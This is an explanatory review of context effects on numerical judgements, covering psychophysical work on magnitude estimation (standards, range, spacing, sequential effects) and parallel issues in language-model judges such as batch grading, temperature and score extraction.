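# Context effects on graded judgements: order, anchors and standards in magnitude estimation and in language-model judges

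## How people and language models are asked to give numbers

A context effect occurs when other items, other numbers or the order of presentation change the judgement of an item that has itself stayed the same. Psychophysics, the study of how the physical strength of a stimulus relates to how strong it seems, has long documented such effects in people who assign numbers to tones, lights and shapes. Researchers have since asked whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, show them too. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. LLM judges, which are language models that score, accept or compare texts, are now used on a large scale.

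### Magnitude estimation and the power law

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s. In this method, a person gives each stimulus a number in proportion to how strong it seems. In a typical session, the experimenter plays a tone and tells the listener that its loudness is 10. The listener should then give 20 to a tone that seems twice as loud, 5 to one that seems half as loud, and 100 to one that seems ten times as loud. The first tone is the standard, which the experimenter presents as the reference for the others, and the number 10 is the modulus. A Hanover College teaching page uses "modulus" for the tone itself, but it is useful to keep the terms separate because an experimenter can change the number without changing the tone. Some experimenters drop the standard and let listeners pick their own first number, and psychophysicists have long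 disputed which version distorts judgements less.

From data of this kind Stevens concluded that the numbers follow a power law:

R = kS^b

R is the response, S the physical intensity of the stimulus, and b an exponent that fixes how fast the response grows with intensity. The constant k only sets the size of the numbers. If the experimenter calls the standard 100 instead of 10, a listener who keeps the ratios intact gives answers ten times as large, so k rises tenfold and b stays where it was. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b:

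log R = b log S + log k

An exponent of 1, roughly what people produce for the length of lines, means that judged and physical size grow in step. Below 1 the judgements are compressed. Loudness, as Stevens put it in a lecture, *Calculating the Perceived Level of Light and Sound*, grows about as the cube root of sound intensity, so a sound needs eight times the intensity to seem twice as loud. (Measured in sound pressure, whose square gives the intensity, the exponent is two-thirds.)

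The exponent varies more than the formula suggests. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, cite loudness exponents from 0.24 to 0.85 in earlier work and suspect that the response scale is partly responsible. If the reference is 10, ratings of weaker stimuli must fit between 0 and 10, while ratings of stronger ones have no upper limit. Twenty people rated the brightness of grey rectangles on the usual scale and on a reversed one, where larger numbers meant darker. On the reversed scale, their ratings of bright rectangles became more extreme and their ratings of dark ones less extreme, as expected if people think in differences when the task calls for ratios. In a second study, 34 people first chose "brighter" or "darker" and then estimated by how much, always using numbers above the reference. This method gave a roughly straight relation between luminance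 and judged brightness, where the standard method typically gives a curve. The samples are small, but the result matters for every experiment that infers perception from numerical ratings, because people's ratings can change even when what they see or hear does not.

### How a language model produces a score

An LLM judge receives a text prompt that usually contains the task, a rubric (the criteria for a good or bad mark), the scale and the item. In a typical prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the criteria are helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the model must answer with one whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation.

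The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numerals. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Where the score belongs, these probabilities form a distribution over possible scores. The evaluator can keep the most likely score, or multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example of the second method, in which a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 produce a score of 34.

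The choice between the weighted score and the most likely score affects how large a context effect appears. If an earlier item in the prompt moves the probabilities of 30 and 40 from 60/40 to 40/60, the weighted score rises only from 34 to 36, but the most likely score jumps from 30 to 40. A larger move, from 90/10 to 60/40, leaves the most likely score at 30. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the weighted mean with the most likely token 120 times and found that the weighted mean identified the better of two answers more accurately in 92 of them. The most likely token often left the two answers tied. They also found that written reasoning before the score narrows the distribution. On one benchmark of paired answers, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1,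 was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

Reading a score from token probabilities can go wrong on a 0–100 scale because the number may take more than one token. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) almost always began with a single digit, so a program that read only the first token would have recorded 85 as 8.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the unadjusted probabilities, so a second call with the same prompt can return a different score. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 texts five times at each of three temperatures. The average spread of the five scores rose with temperature, from 0.07 to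 0.59 to 1.01, but the ranking of the texts by mean score matched the intended ranking equally well at each temperature (a rank correlation of about 0.88). Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, as Yagubyan notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), because rounding and the way a provider's computers group requests can differ from call to call.

An experimenter who changes the context therefore needs to know how much scores vary when nothing changes. Averaging over repeated calls reduces the random part of that variation but doesn't correct a judge's general leniency or harshness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, says that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". In that study, general leniency or harshness differed by no more than 9 points in 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7 for any of 11 judges.

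### One item, a batch or a pair

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one item at a time on a scale. If each item gets a new prompt that contains no earlier items or scores, the judge works in a fresh context. No human listener can judge a series of tones this way, because listeners remember the previous tones when they judge the next one.

Batch grading puts several items into one shared prompt or conversation, which lowers costs because the instructions need to appear only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, cite a study in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. The batch template in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tells the model to grade each student answer "independently" and then lists the answers one below the other. This instruction does not ensure independence. A model writing the twelfth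 verdict in a batch of 25 has already read the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar point out that nothing in the usual design of these models prevents this material from influencing the twelfth verdict.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, instead of giving a score. Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise grading to miss subtle differences between answers, and its scores to fluctuate more when the judge model changes. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. A benchmark can avoid this by comparing every system with a single one, the anchor model. A hundred systems then need only 99 comparisons, but every result depends on that one opponent.

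A forced choice can also exaggerate a small difference between two items. Yagubyan had two judge models assess 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times in each format. On a ten-point scale, the mean scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners when asked to choose, and on average 13.6% of the choices went against the majority verdict for the same pair. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of those reversals may be due to order rather than chance. In a pairwise comparison, an experimenter can replace the other item or change its position but cannot remove it.

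### What a context can do to a set of scores

An anchor is any number or item in view that may shift a judgement, even if nobody meant it as a reference. Anchors can include scores left over from earlier in a conversation as well as standards, which are chosen as references.

Context can shift a judgement in either direction. Assimilation is a shift towards the surrounding items or earlier responses, and contrast is a shift away from them. Suppose an essay earns 6 in a fresh context. After a run of excellent essays with scores of 9, a 7 would be assimilation and a 5 would be contrast. After a run of poor essays with scores of 2, a 5 would be assimilation and a 7 would be contrast. A rise or fall therefore can't be classified without knowing what came before. Both effects can occur in the same data. *A Memory Model of Sequential Effects in Scaling Tasks* (Lockhead and King, 1983) describes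 judgements of tones that shift towards the previous tone and away from tones several trials back.

Context effects differ in form as well as direction. A context can shift all the scores in a set, stretch or compress them, or change their rank order. The invented scores below are for five essays on a ten-point scale with a pass mark of 7.

| Essay | Fresh context | Shifted | Compressed | Reordered |
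|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Passes | D, E | C, D, E | E | C, E |

All three forms matter for a pass mark, because any of them can move an essay across it. In the last column two essays still pass, but C has replaced D, a change visible only from the names. Small effects are enough to change decisions if many items lie near the pass mark. Xie and Alanwar calculate that, for normally distributed scores and a pass mark at the median, a change of context flips 4.5% of decisions when context accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, and 14.4% when it accounts for 10%.

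A mean score shows the shift but not the rest, at least when the compression is towards the middle of the set. Compression towards 9 would also raise the mean. The mean also hides rises and falls that cancel out.

A leaderboard depends only on the order of the systems' scores. Shifting every system's scores by the same amount doesn't change that order, but unequal shifts can. For example, the ranking can be wrong if one system's answers are in a batch that the judge marks generously and a rival's are in a batch that it marks harshly. Compression also preserves the order, but it narrows the gaps between scores, so random variation can change the order more easily, and on a scale of whole numbers some scores become tied.

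Ordinary correlation is poor at detecting these changes, because the shifted and the compressed scores both correlate perfectly with the fresh ones. For this reason, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prefer the intraclass correlation in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. It measures absolute agreement, so it drops when one rater gives systematically higher numbers than another.

The same distinctions apply to the logarithms of magnitude estimates. A listener who raises every number by 20% has changed k, which moves the whole line up. A change in b changes the line's slope, which stretches or compresses the logarithms.

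### Four statistics

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation. The five fresh scores above have a standard deviation of 1.58, so a shift of one point gives a d of 0.63. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same one-point shift gives a larger d when the scores are closer together, so the divisor is worth checking each time. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead. If every essay rises by exactly one point, that standard deviation is zero and d has no finite value.

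A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Yagubyan reports a mean rate of minority verdicts of 13.3% for one of his judges, with an interval from 7.7% to 19.4%. The interval is wide because the average is taken over only 29 questions, which differ a lot. If the interval around a context effect includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but this is weaker than evidence that there is none.

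Log-odds suit decisions with two outcomes, such as pass or fail. The odds are the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a fail, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when the probability of a pass is 50% and about 2.2 when it is 90%. Statisticians use them because a percentage near 0 or 100 can move only a little further in that direction. Adding 0.41 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a pass rate of 50% to 60% but a pass rate of 90% only to about 93%.

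Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs that are in the same order in both, subtracting the number in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Five essays make ten pairs, and only C and D have swapped places in the reordered column, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8.

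## Experiments on people that change the range, the spacing or the standard

If the exponent b in Stevens's power law describes a sense such as hearing, it should stay the same when an experimenter changes the standard or the set of tones. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this by giving people different standards or sets of stimuli and comparing the numbers they assign to the same items.

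### Moving the standard

In 1955 Engen and Levy asked 60 people to judge weights and brightnesses against a low, a middle or a high standard. *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* (Bernasconi and Seri, 2016) reports that the exponent was highest with the middle standard, and lists several later experiments with the same result. The choice of standard therefore changes the ratios between people's numbers as well as their overall size. If the heaviest weight in a set is 100 times the lightest, a person whose exponent is 1 gives a highest number 100 times the lowest. If a standard near one end of the range lowered the exponent to 0.8, the highest number would be only about 40 times the lowest.

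In 1961 Hellman and Zwislocki gave nine listeners five standards, from 40 to 90 decibels above the threshold of hearing, and assigned the number 10 to each. *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes* (Zwislocki and Goodman, 1980) reprints the results. By Stevens's cube-root rule, a tone 50 decibels stronger seems about 46 times as loud. Listeners who kept ratios intact would give any tone a number about 46 times as high with the weakest standard as with the strongest, and the five sets of answers would form parallel lines on logarithmic axes. The lines were roughly parallel for tones louder than the standard. For softer tones, they converged on the numbers that other listeners had chosen without any standard, so the standard mattered less as the tones became fainter.

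Stevens's own 1956 data have the same pattern. Sixteen people first judged loudness with a 30-decibel tone as 1, and then with a 120-decibel tone as 100. By the cube-root rule, the louder tone seems 1,000 times as loud as the softer one, so the numbers given with the first reference should be ten times as high as those given with the second. The answers fitted this prediction near each reference, but far from the references they fell on a line between the two predicted ones.

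Listeners can also stop following the modulus during a session. In a 1973 experiment by Ward, listeners learned at the start that a 56-decibel tone was 10. The tone recurred unannounced, and by the end they gave it 2.08 on average. Zwislocki and Goodman pointed out that this is almost exactly the value for 56 decibels on the middle line in Stevens's data. They concluded that people have their own natural scale and drift back to it when nobody reminds them of the modulus.

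Judgements made against different standards may also be inconsistent with one another. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) asked separate groups how dark a pattern of dots looked compared with a standard of 12, 18 or 27 dots. The standard was assigned the value 100. If people judge ratios, the darkness of 90 dots relative to 12 should equal the darkness of 90 relative to 27 multiplied by the darkness of 27 relative to 12. That calculation gave 1,593, or about 16 times as dark, but people who had the 12-dot standard answered 746 on average, or about 7.5 times as dark. When the same people judged all the pairs in another experiment, the rule held reasonably well, so much of the conflict comes from combining answers from people who worked with different standards.

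Fagot and Pokorny (1989), in *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*, tried to correct for the effect of the standard. In their model, each standard multiplies people's answers by one constant for stimuli weaker than the standard and by another for stronger ones. Suppose a standard of 100 raises the answers for all lighter weights by 20%. A weight that should get 50 gets 60, and one that should get 25 gets 30, but the ratio between them is still 2. Fagot and Pokorny therefore calculated exponents from ratios between answers that shared a standard and lay on the same side of it. For 12 people who judged heaviness and loudness, this almost eliminated the effect of the standard on the exponent.

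### Widening the range

The exponent usually falls when the stimuli cover a wider range. As an extreme case that might explain this, suppose people always spread the numbers from 1 to 10 over whatever they are judging. If the strongest stimulus is ten times the weakest, the exponent is 1. If it is a hundred times the weakest, the same numbers must cover twice the distance on a logarithmic axis, and the exponent is 0.5. People who judged pure ratios would have the same exponent in both cases. Poulton concluded in 1968 that range alone accounted for about a third of the variance in Stevens's published exponents, which Stevens had attributed to differences between the senses.

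The evidence for the range effect comes mainly from group averages. Bernasconi and Seri mention one study of individuals that did not support the effect and another that found only a slight fall in the exponent. They also cite Kowal's suggestion that the position of the standard may partly cause the effect. For example, adding only stronger stimuli moves the middle of the range away from a fixed standard.

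The standard cannot be the whole explanation. According to Fagot and Pokorny, Robert and Martha Teghtsoonian found in 1978 that range affected the exponents for loudness and distance even when people had no standard. In *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision*, however, Gottesman, Rubin and Legge (1981) asked people to judge the contrast of striped patterns without a modulus, and the exponents stayed near 0.7 whatever the range. Spacing had only small effects.

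Robert Teghtsoonian had earlier applied the idea to whole senses, proposing that people use about the same range of numbers for every sense, from the weakest stimulus it can detect to the strongest. A sense that covers a very wide physical range, such as hearing, would then have a low exponent. The exponent times the logarithm of the physical range should be constant, and for the senses it is about 1.53, so the strongest stimulus gets a number about 34 times as high as the weakest. Rubin (1976), in *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum*, got 3.83, a ratio of nearly 7,000, when people judged how often words occur in English. People can evidently use a much wider range of numbers when they are not judging sensations.

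The example answers in the instructions also affect people's judgements. Mellers and Birnbaum gave one group examples that went up to 300 ("3 times as dark") and another group examples that went up to 900. Both groups were free to go beyond the examples, but the second group gave much higher numbers to the same dot patterns. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the exponent depends largely on the ranges of the stimuli and responses, both of which the experimenter controls.

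### Absolute magnitude estimation

If people have a natural scale and a standard pulls them away from it, dropping the standard should give cleaner data. Zwislocki and Goodman proposed absolute magnitude estimation in 1980 based on this idea. The method uses no standard or modulus. The experimenter tells listeners to choose a number that feels as large as the tone feels loud, to concentrate on the present tone, and to ignore the numbers they gave before.

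The claim that people judge on an absolute scale is stronger than Stevens's claim of a ratio scale, on which only the ratios between the numbers matter. An absolute scale also has a fixed unit, so a tone that gets 4 should get 4 whatever else the listener has heard. Zwislocki and Goodman derived five predictions from this. The scale should be the same for different groups of listeners, and the same whether listeners choose numbers for tones or adjust tones to match numbers. It should also not depend on practice, the first stimulus or the range.

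Zwislocki and Goodman tested the predictions on 78 people in six series of experiments. In the range series, one group of six heard tones between 6 and 54 decibels above threshold, and another group of six heard tones between 30 and 78. Both groups gave practically the same numbers to the levels in both ranges, and still did after swapping ranges. In another series, 12 children aged five and six judged the lengths of lines. They knew no fractions and few numbers above 99, yet their numbers matched those of six adults, except that they gave 1 to very short lines that adults rated below 1. The researchers suggested that children learn what numbers mean by counting objects, where the unit is fixed, and later apply the same unit to length and loudness.

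The results for the first stimulus were less clear. Eighteen listeners began with a tone at 6, 36 or 78 decibels above threshold. Those who began with the faintest tone tended to give the highest numbers afterwards, and those who began with the loudest tended to give the lowest. Zwislocki and Goodman called this effect small and attributed it to people's reluctance to use extreme numbers. They also found that, on average, people gave a faint first tone a low number and a loud one a high number, although they had never done such a task before, which is good evidence that the first answers were not arbitrary.

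However, finding no clear difference between the groups is weak evidence that context has no effect, because the groups were too small to rule out sizeable effects. Individual units differed by more than a factor of ten, with a geometric standard deviation of about 7, so about two-thirds of people fall between the average divided by 7 and the average multiplied by 7. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of six would typically differ by a factor of about three by chance. Comparing the same listeners before and after a swap gives stronger evidence, because differences between people cancel out.

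### Which triangles people see first

Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested the prediction about the first stimulus with whole blocks of stimuli. They projected white triangles onto a dark screen for 40 undergraduates in four groups. Each triangle had twice the area of the next smaller one. One group began with triangles of 1.5 to 24 square centimetres, and the others began with 6 to 96, 48 to 768, or 192 to 3,072. Each group then went on to the remaining blocks. The students were given no standard or modulus, could use any positive number, including fractions, and had practised on ten lines.

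Two of these groups judged the same ten triangles from the same projector position, but one saw the five small ones first and the other the five large ones. With an apparent error in the article corrected, the group that saw small triangles first gave numbers about 2.1 times as high as the other group's, and the ratio is also about 2.1 for the two groups at the other projector position. The article gives mean log responses of .800 for small first and .269 for large first. The logarithms are to base 10, because the article's slopes and intercepts reproduce the .269 in that base, so the printed means would make the ratio 3.4. But the same slopes and intercepts give .601 for small first and .800 for a different group, whose printed mean is .601, so the two means appear to be swapped.

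In both comparisons, people who started with small triangles gave higher numbers, so the shift is a contrast effect. Foley and colleagues think people choose first answers near the middle of the numbers they expect to use, to leave room for smaller and larger stimuli, and then try to stay consistent. Someone who gives 5 to a small triangle then has to give a big triangle a much higher number than someone who gave 5 to a medium one.

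Comparing only the first blocks avoids any influence from earlier blocks. In the lines fitted by Foley and colleagues, people who began with the block of small triangles gave about 4.4 to its largest triangle (24 square centimetres). People who began with the block of large triangles gave about 2.4 to its smallest (48 square centimetres), so the triangle with twice the area got roughly half the number.

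The numbers were only partly relative. The average response was 1.7 in the small block and 5.4 in the large one, a ratio of about 3. The ratio would have been 1 if people had fitted the same numbers to any block, and about 9 if the slopes within the blocks had continued across the gap between them. On a logarithmic scale, the observed ratio is about halfway between these two values, which represent purely relative and absolute judgement.

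Reviewers of an early version objected that the instructions differed from Zwislocki and Goodman's and that moving the projector might have affected the judgements. Foley and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 20 undergraduates, using two fixed projectors and instructions worded almost the same as Zwislocki and Goodman's. Ten people first judged triangles of 1.5 to 24 square centimetres, and the other ten first judged triangles of 768 to 12,288 square centimetres. Each group then judged the other set.

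| Triangles | Mean log response, small first | Mean log response, large first | Ratio of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | .90 | .48 | 2.6 |
| Five smallest | .07 | −.17 | 1.7 |
| Five largest | 1.73 | 1.14 | 3.9 |

The difference for the five smallest triangles was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Both groups then saw the same 25 further stimuli in the same order. In an analysis of the first judgement of each triangle at each projector position, the small-first group's numbers were still 2.3 times as high as the other group's, so the new wording had not removed the effect.

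Foley and colleagues also read values off Zwislocki and Goodman's graphs. They estimated that the first tone could change the average response to an 80-decibel sound from about 17 to about 80, an effect Zwislocki and Goodman had called small. For the first session of the range series, they calculated slopes of .70 to .79 for the group with soft tones and .42 to .55 for the group with loud ones. The exponents therefore differed even though the two groups gave similar numbers for the tones they shared. Foley and colleagues agreed that experimenters should avoid a standard and modulus, but saw little else to gain from the absolute method.

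### Spacing and range-frequency theory

Mellers and Birnbaum changed only the spacing of the stimuli and kept the smallest and largest fixed, unlike experiments that move the whole block of stimuli up or down. Each of their 883 undergraduates received a sheet with 11 dot patterns. Six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, were on every sheet. The other five had between 14 and 23 dots on one version of the sheet and between 47 and 77 on the other. The 40-dot pattern was therefore the ninth lightest on the first version but the fourth lightest on the second.

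Spacing had similar effects on ratings from 1 to 5, ratings from 1 to 100 and magnitude estimates. People spread their numbers out where the patterns were crowded together. When most patterns were light, the numbers rose quickly at the light end and slowly at the dark end, and the reverse happened when most were dark. As a result, the middle patterns got higher numbers when most patterns were light than when most were dark.

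Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory explains this as a compromise between two habits. People divide the range between the lowest and the highest item into equal parts, and they also try to use all parts of the response scale equally often. In its simplest form, the theory is:

R = w × (range value) + (1 − w) × (rank value)

The range value is the item's distance from the lowest item divided by the range. The rank value is the number of items below the item divided by the number of other items. Both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the range value. On a scale from 1 to 10, the score is 1 + 9R. The invented sets below all contain an item with a value of 6, and w is 0.5.

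| Set | Range value of 6 | Rank value of 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 20 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

The first two sets have the same lowest and highest items, so the difference of 2.7 points comes entirely from rank. If people used only the range (w = 1), the item would score 6 in both sets. If they used only rank, it would score 8.2 in the first and 2.8 in the second. The third set differs from the first only in its top item, and the wider range lowers the score from 7.1 to 5.8.

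Within one set, the theory always predicts higher scores for larger items, because a larger item has both a higher range value and a higher rank. But comparing scores between sets is risky. The item of size 7 in the second set scores 5.8, while the smaller item in the first set scores 7.1.

Harry Helson's older adaptation-level theory holds that people judge items against a single reference level, roughly the average of what they have experienced. Items above that level seem large and items below it seem small. This also predicts contrast, since a set of mostly small items lowers the level and makes a 6 seem larger. The two theories make different predictions when sets have the same average. The sets {1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 10} both average 4.8, so if the level is a plain average, the 6 should get the same score in each. Range-frequency theory predicts 7.1 in the first and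 6.2 in the second, because four items lie below the 6 in the first set and only three in the second. Range-frequency theory also predicts the bend that Mellers and Birnbaum found in the ratings, where scores meet at the two ends and separate in the middle.

### The dispute over dropping the standard

Mellers then used dot patterns to test whether absolute magnitude estimation reduces the effect of spacing. Mellers (1983) explains in *Reply to Zwislocki's views on "absolute" scaling* that the method was as sensitive to spacing as category ratings and ordinary magnitude estimates were. It also made the responses more variable, because people who choose their own unit differ more from one another than people who share a modulus. This extra variation makes a context effect of the same size harder to detect.

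Zwislocki replied that her data were biased and that the range of darkness was too small. He wondered whether the effect occurs only when people see all the stimuli at once. He also argued that if people produce an absolute scale under one set of conditions, then such a scale can exist, even if they fail to produce one under others. Physical laws also hold only under specified conditions. For example, a penny and a feather fall at the same rate only in a vacuum.

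Mellers answered that a small range would have made a context effect harder to find, and that Parducci had found effects of spacing when people saw stimuli one at a time. Her main objection was that Zwislocki's argument made the theory impossible to refute, because he could blame any failure on the conditions. Physicists can explain why the feather falls more slowly in air because they have a theory of air resistance, but Zwislocki had no comparable theory of the biases he blamed for her results.

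George Gescheider, another psychophysicist, defended the method on different grounds. Foley and colleagues cite his 1988 review for the view that the method minimizes context effects. In 1989 he and Collins compared the numbers people gave to lines and tones with the matches they made directly between lines and tones. They argued that the two sets of results did not agree simply because people use the same range of numbers for both lines and tones. Foley and colleagues replied that more than 78% of the participants produced data fully consistent with that simpler explanation.

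Mellers has the stronger argument about context. Spacing and the first stimuli affected judgements even without a standard, and these effects remained when Foley's second experiment followed Zwislocki and Goodman's instructions more closely. People do arrive with some shared sense of which numbers suit which sensations, as the defenders argue and Foley and colleagues accept, but it is too loose to fix the unit. Lockhead later went further in *Absolute Judgments Are Relative*, arguing that people always judge a stimulus relative to its context and their memories.

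In Fagot and Pokorny's experiment, exponents from judgements made without a standard depended heavily on which part of the range they came from. This effect was much stronger than the effect of using different standards, once the bias from those standards had been corrected. The comparison favours a standard whose bias the experimenter can estimate and remove, but it does not show that an uncorrected standard is better than none. Another option is to train people on a fixed scale before they judge anything new. Boring (2004) reports that this method, called constrained scaling, substantially reduces variation both between people and within one person's answers.

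### Changes in the numbers and changes in perception

A dot pattern may get a higher number because it looks darker, or because the person now uses higher numbers for the same darkness. Scores for single items cannot separate these explanations, so Mellers and Birnbaum asked 80 other people to compare the patterns in pairs and judge either the difference or the ratio in darkness. In the earlier experiment, people who saw mostly light patterns had given scores that were further apart for 12 and 18 dots than for 60 and 90, while people who saw mostly dark patterns had done the reverse. If spacing had changed how dark the patterns looked, the comparisons should have reversed in the same way. But the order of the judged differences was almost the same whether the sheet had mostly light or mostly dark patterns, so spacing had changed how people turned darkness into numbers.

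In a third experiment, people compared two unlike qualities, the darkness of dot patterns and the size of circles. This time, the range and spacing of the patterns did affect the underlying values. Darkness and size have no common unit. Mellers and Birnbaum suggested that people compare each item's position within its own set, so that a fairly dark pattern matches a fairly large circle.

Experiments with tones and lines suggest that context can also change perception. Armstrong and Marks (1997), in *Differential effects of stimulus context on perceived length*, describe a study in which listeners heard mostly soft low-pitched tones and loud high-pitched ones, or the reverse. The same low-pitched tone sounded as loud as a high-pitched tone of 73 decibels in the first case and one of 57 decibels in the second. Helson's theory could explain this if each pitch had its own adaptation level. But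 later experiments traced the shift to the loud tones and found no contribution from the soft ones, which fits a temporary loss of sensitivity after strong stimuli better than a comparison with an average.

Armstrong and Marks mostly avoided numbers in their own experiments. People saw a vertical and a horizontal line one after the other and chose the longer. A vertical line normally looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. The horizontal line had to be between 3% and 15% longer to look equal, depending on the other lines in the session. In *The stimulus range effect*, Parker and Schneider also avoided numerical ratings, asking listeners to compare the loudness intervals between tones. They present their results as evidence that hearing itself adjusts to the range. Asking for comparisons instead of scores removed the effect of spacing on judgements of dot patterns, but judgements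 of lines and tones still depended on context.

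## Trial-by-trial records of human judgements

People's answers also shift from one trial to the next within a session. Psychologists measure these shifts by playing tones in random order, so that a loud tone is as likely to follow a soft one as another loud one. If listeners judged each tone on its own, the average answer to a 60-decibel tone would be the same whatever came before it, so any consistent difference must come from the listener. Averaging over the session hides these differences, because answers that are too high after loud tones cancel answers that are too low after soft ones.

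Answers usually move towards the previous stimulus and away from earlier ones. Holland and Lockhead found this in *Sequential effects in absolute judgments of loudness*, where answers moved away from tones two to five trials back. *Sequential Effects in Judgments of Loudness* (Jesteadt, Luce and Green, 1977) reprints similar data from Ward and Lockhead, in which an extreme tone shifted the next answer by about half a category on a ten-category scale. In vision, *A Bayesian and efficient observer model explains concurrent attractive and repulsive history biases in visual perception* reports that people's estimates of a visual pattern's tilt moved towards the previous pattern and away from the one four trials back. *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* describes similar effects when people judge what objects cost.

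In one exception, *Response Strategy Reverses Serial Dependence* (Sulem, 2025) found that people who answered slowly shifted their judgements of faces towards the previous face, while people who answered fast shifted theirs away from it. Telling people to hurry also strengthened the shift away.

### Judging each tone against the last one

In ordinary magnitude estimation, listeners have to remember earlier numbers and do some arithmetic with them. If sequence effects come from mistakes in this process, an easier task should reduce them. Lockhead and King therefore asked a man and a woman to judge only the ratio of each tone's loudness to that of the tone just before it. A tone that seemed twice as loud should get 2, and an equally loud one should get 1. The 30 tones ranged from 51 to 80 decibels in one-decibel steps. Each listener gave 396 answers in each of five sessions, and after every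 answer a screen showed the ratio predicted by Stevens's power law with an exponent of 0.67.

Repeated tones give the clearest test, because the right answer is 1 whatever the exponent. The mean answers to repeats ranged from 0.3 for the 52-decibel tone to 2.35 for the 74-decibel tone, a nearly eightfold difference. With few exceptions, the means were below 1 for tones under 64 decibels and above 1 for the rest. So listeners judged the second of two identical loud tones as louder than the first, and the second of two identical soft tones as softer, which means a soft tone had to be physically stronger than the one before it to seem equal.

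The two extreme values are imprecise because only about one trial in 30 was a repeat, which leaves four or five repeats per tone. But the trend also appeared in a larger set of trials. Lockhead and King divided the tones into soft, medium and loud groups and used every trial on which two successive tones came from the same group. Answers were lower when the tone before the pair was loud than when it was soft.

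Fading memory can't explain these results. If every remembered tone grew softer with time, the second of two identical tones would always seem louder than the first, but when a soft tone was repeated, the second seemed softer. A habit of giving middling answers can't explain the results either, because it would bring the answers to repeats closer to 1.

The experiment suggests that comparison with an explicit reference does not remove sequence effects. Both listeners knew which tone to use as the reference, did not need to recall any earlier number, and saw the expected answer after every trial. The effects remained because the reference tone had ended by the time the listeners made the comparison, so they had to rely on their memory of it, which earlier tones had already distorted. However, the reference changed on every trial. Lockhead and King did not test a fixed standard replayed next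 to each tone, which would rely less on memory.

To compare the results with ordinary magnitude estimation, Lockhead and King multiplied each ratio by the calculated loudness of the previous tone. The converted answers moved towards the previous tone and away from tones two to about six trials back, as in an earlier experiment where other listeners estimated the loudness of the same 30 tones. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the two listeners gave ratios that were too close to 1, and multiplying such a ratio by the previous loudness always gives a value too close to that loudness. The conversion does not explain the movement away from older tones in the same way.

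### The response-ratio rule

In 1973 Cross suggested that people keep the ratio between successive numbers equal to the ratio between successive sensations. Luce and Green developed this into the response-ratio hypothesis:

R(now) = R(last) × L(now) / L(last)

R is the number a listener gives and L is the loudness they hear.

Without errors, this rule produces no sequence effects. Each number depends on the one before it, but the ratios cancel along the chain, so a given tone always gets the same number. But a listener who mistakenly gives 12 instead of 10 will give 24 instead of 20 if the next tone seems twice as loud, and later numbers will stay 20% too high until another error offsets the first. Luce and Green instead assumed that listeners form two independent impressions of each tone, using one to judge it and the other to compare it with the next tone.

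If the rule holds exactly, an error should carry over in full, so the slope relating the logarithm of each answer to the logarithm of the previous one should be 1. Jesteadt and colleagues tested this with four listeners who judged 27 tones between 36 and 88 decibels. When they calculated the slope separately for each pair of tones, it averaged only 0.57. The carry-over was strong when the two tones were close in level and almost absent when they were far apart.

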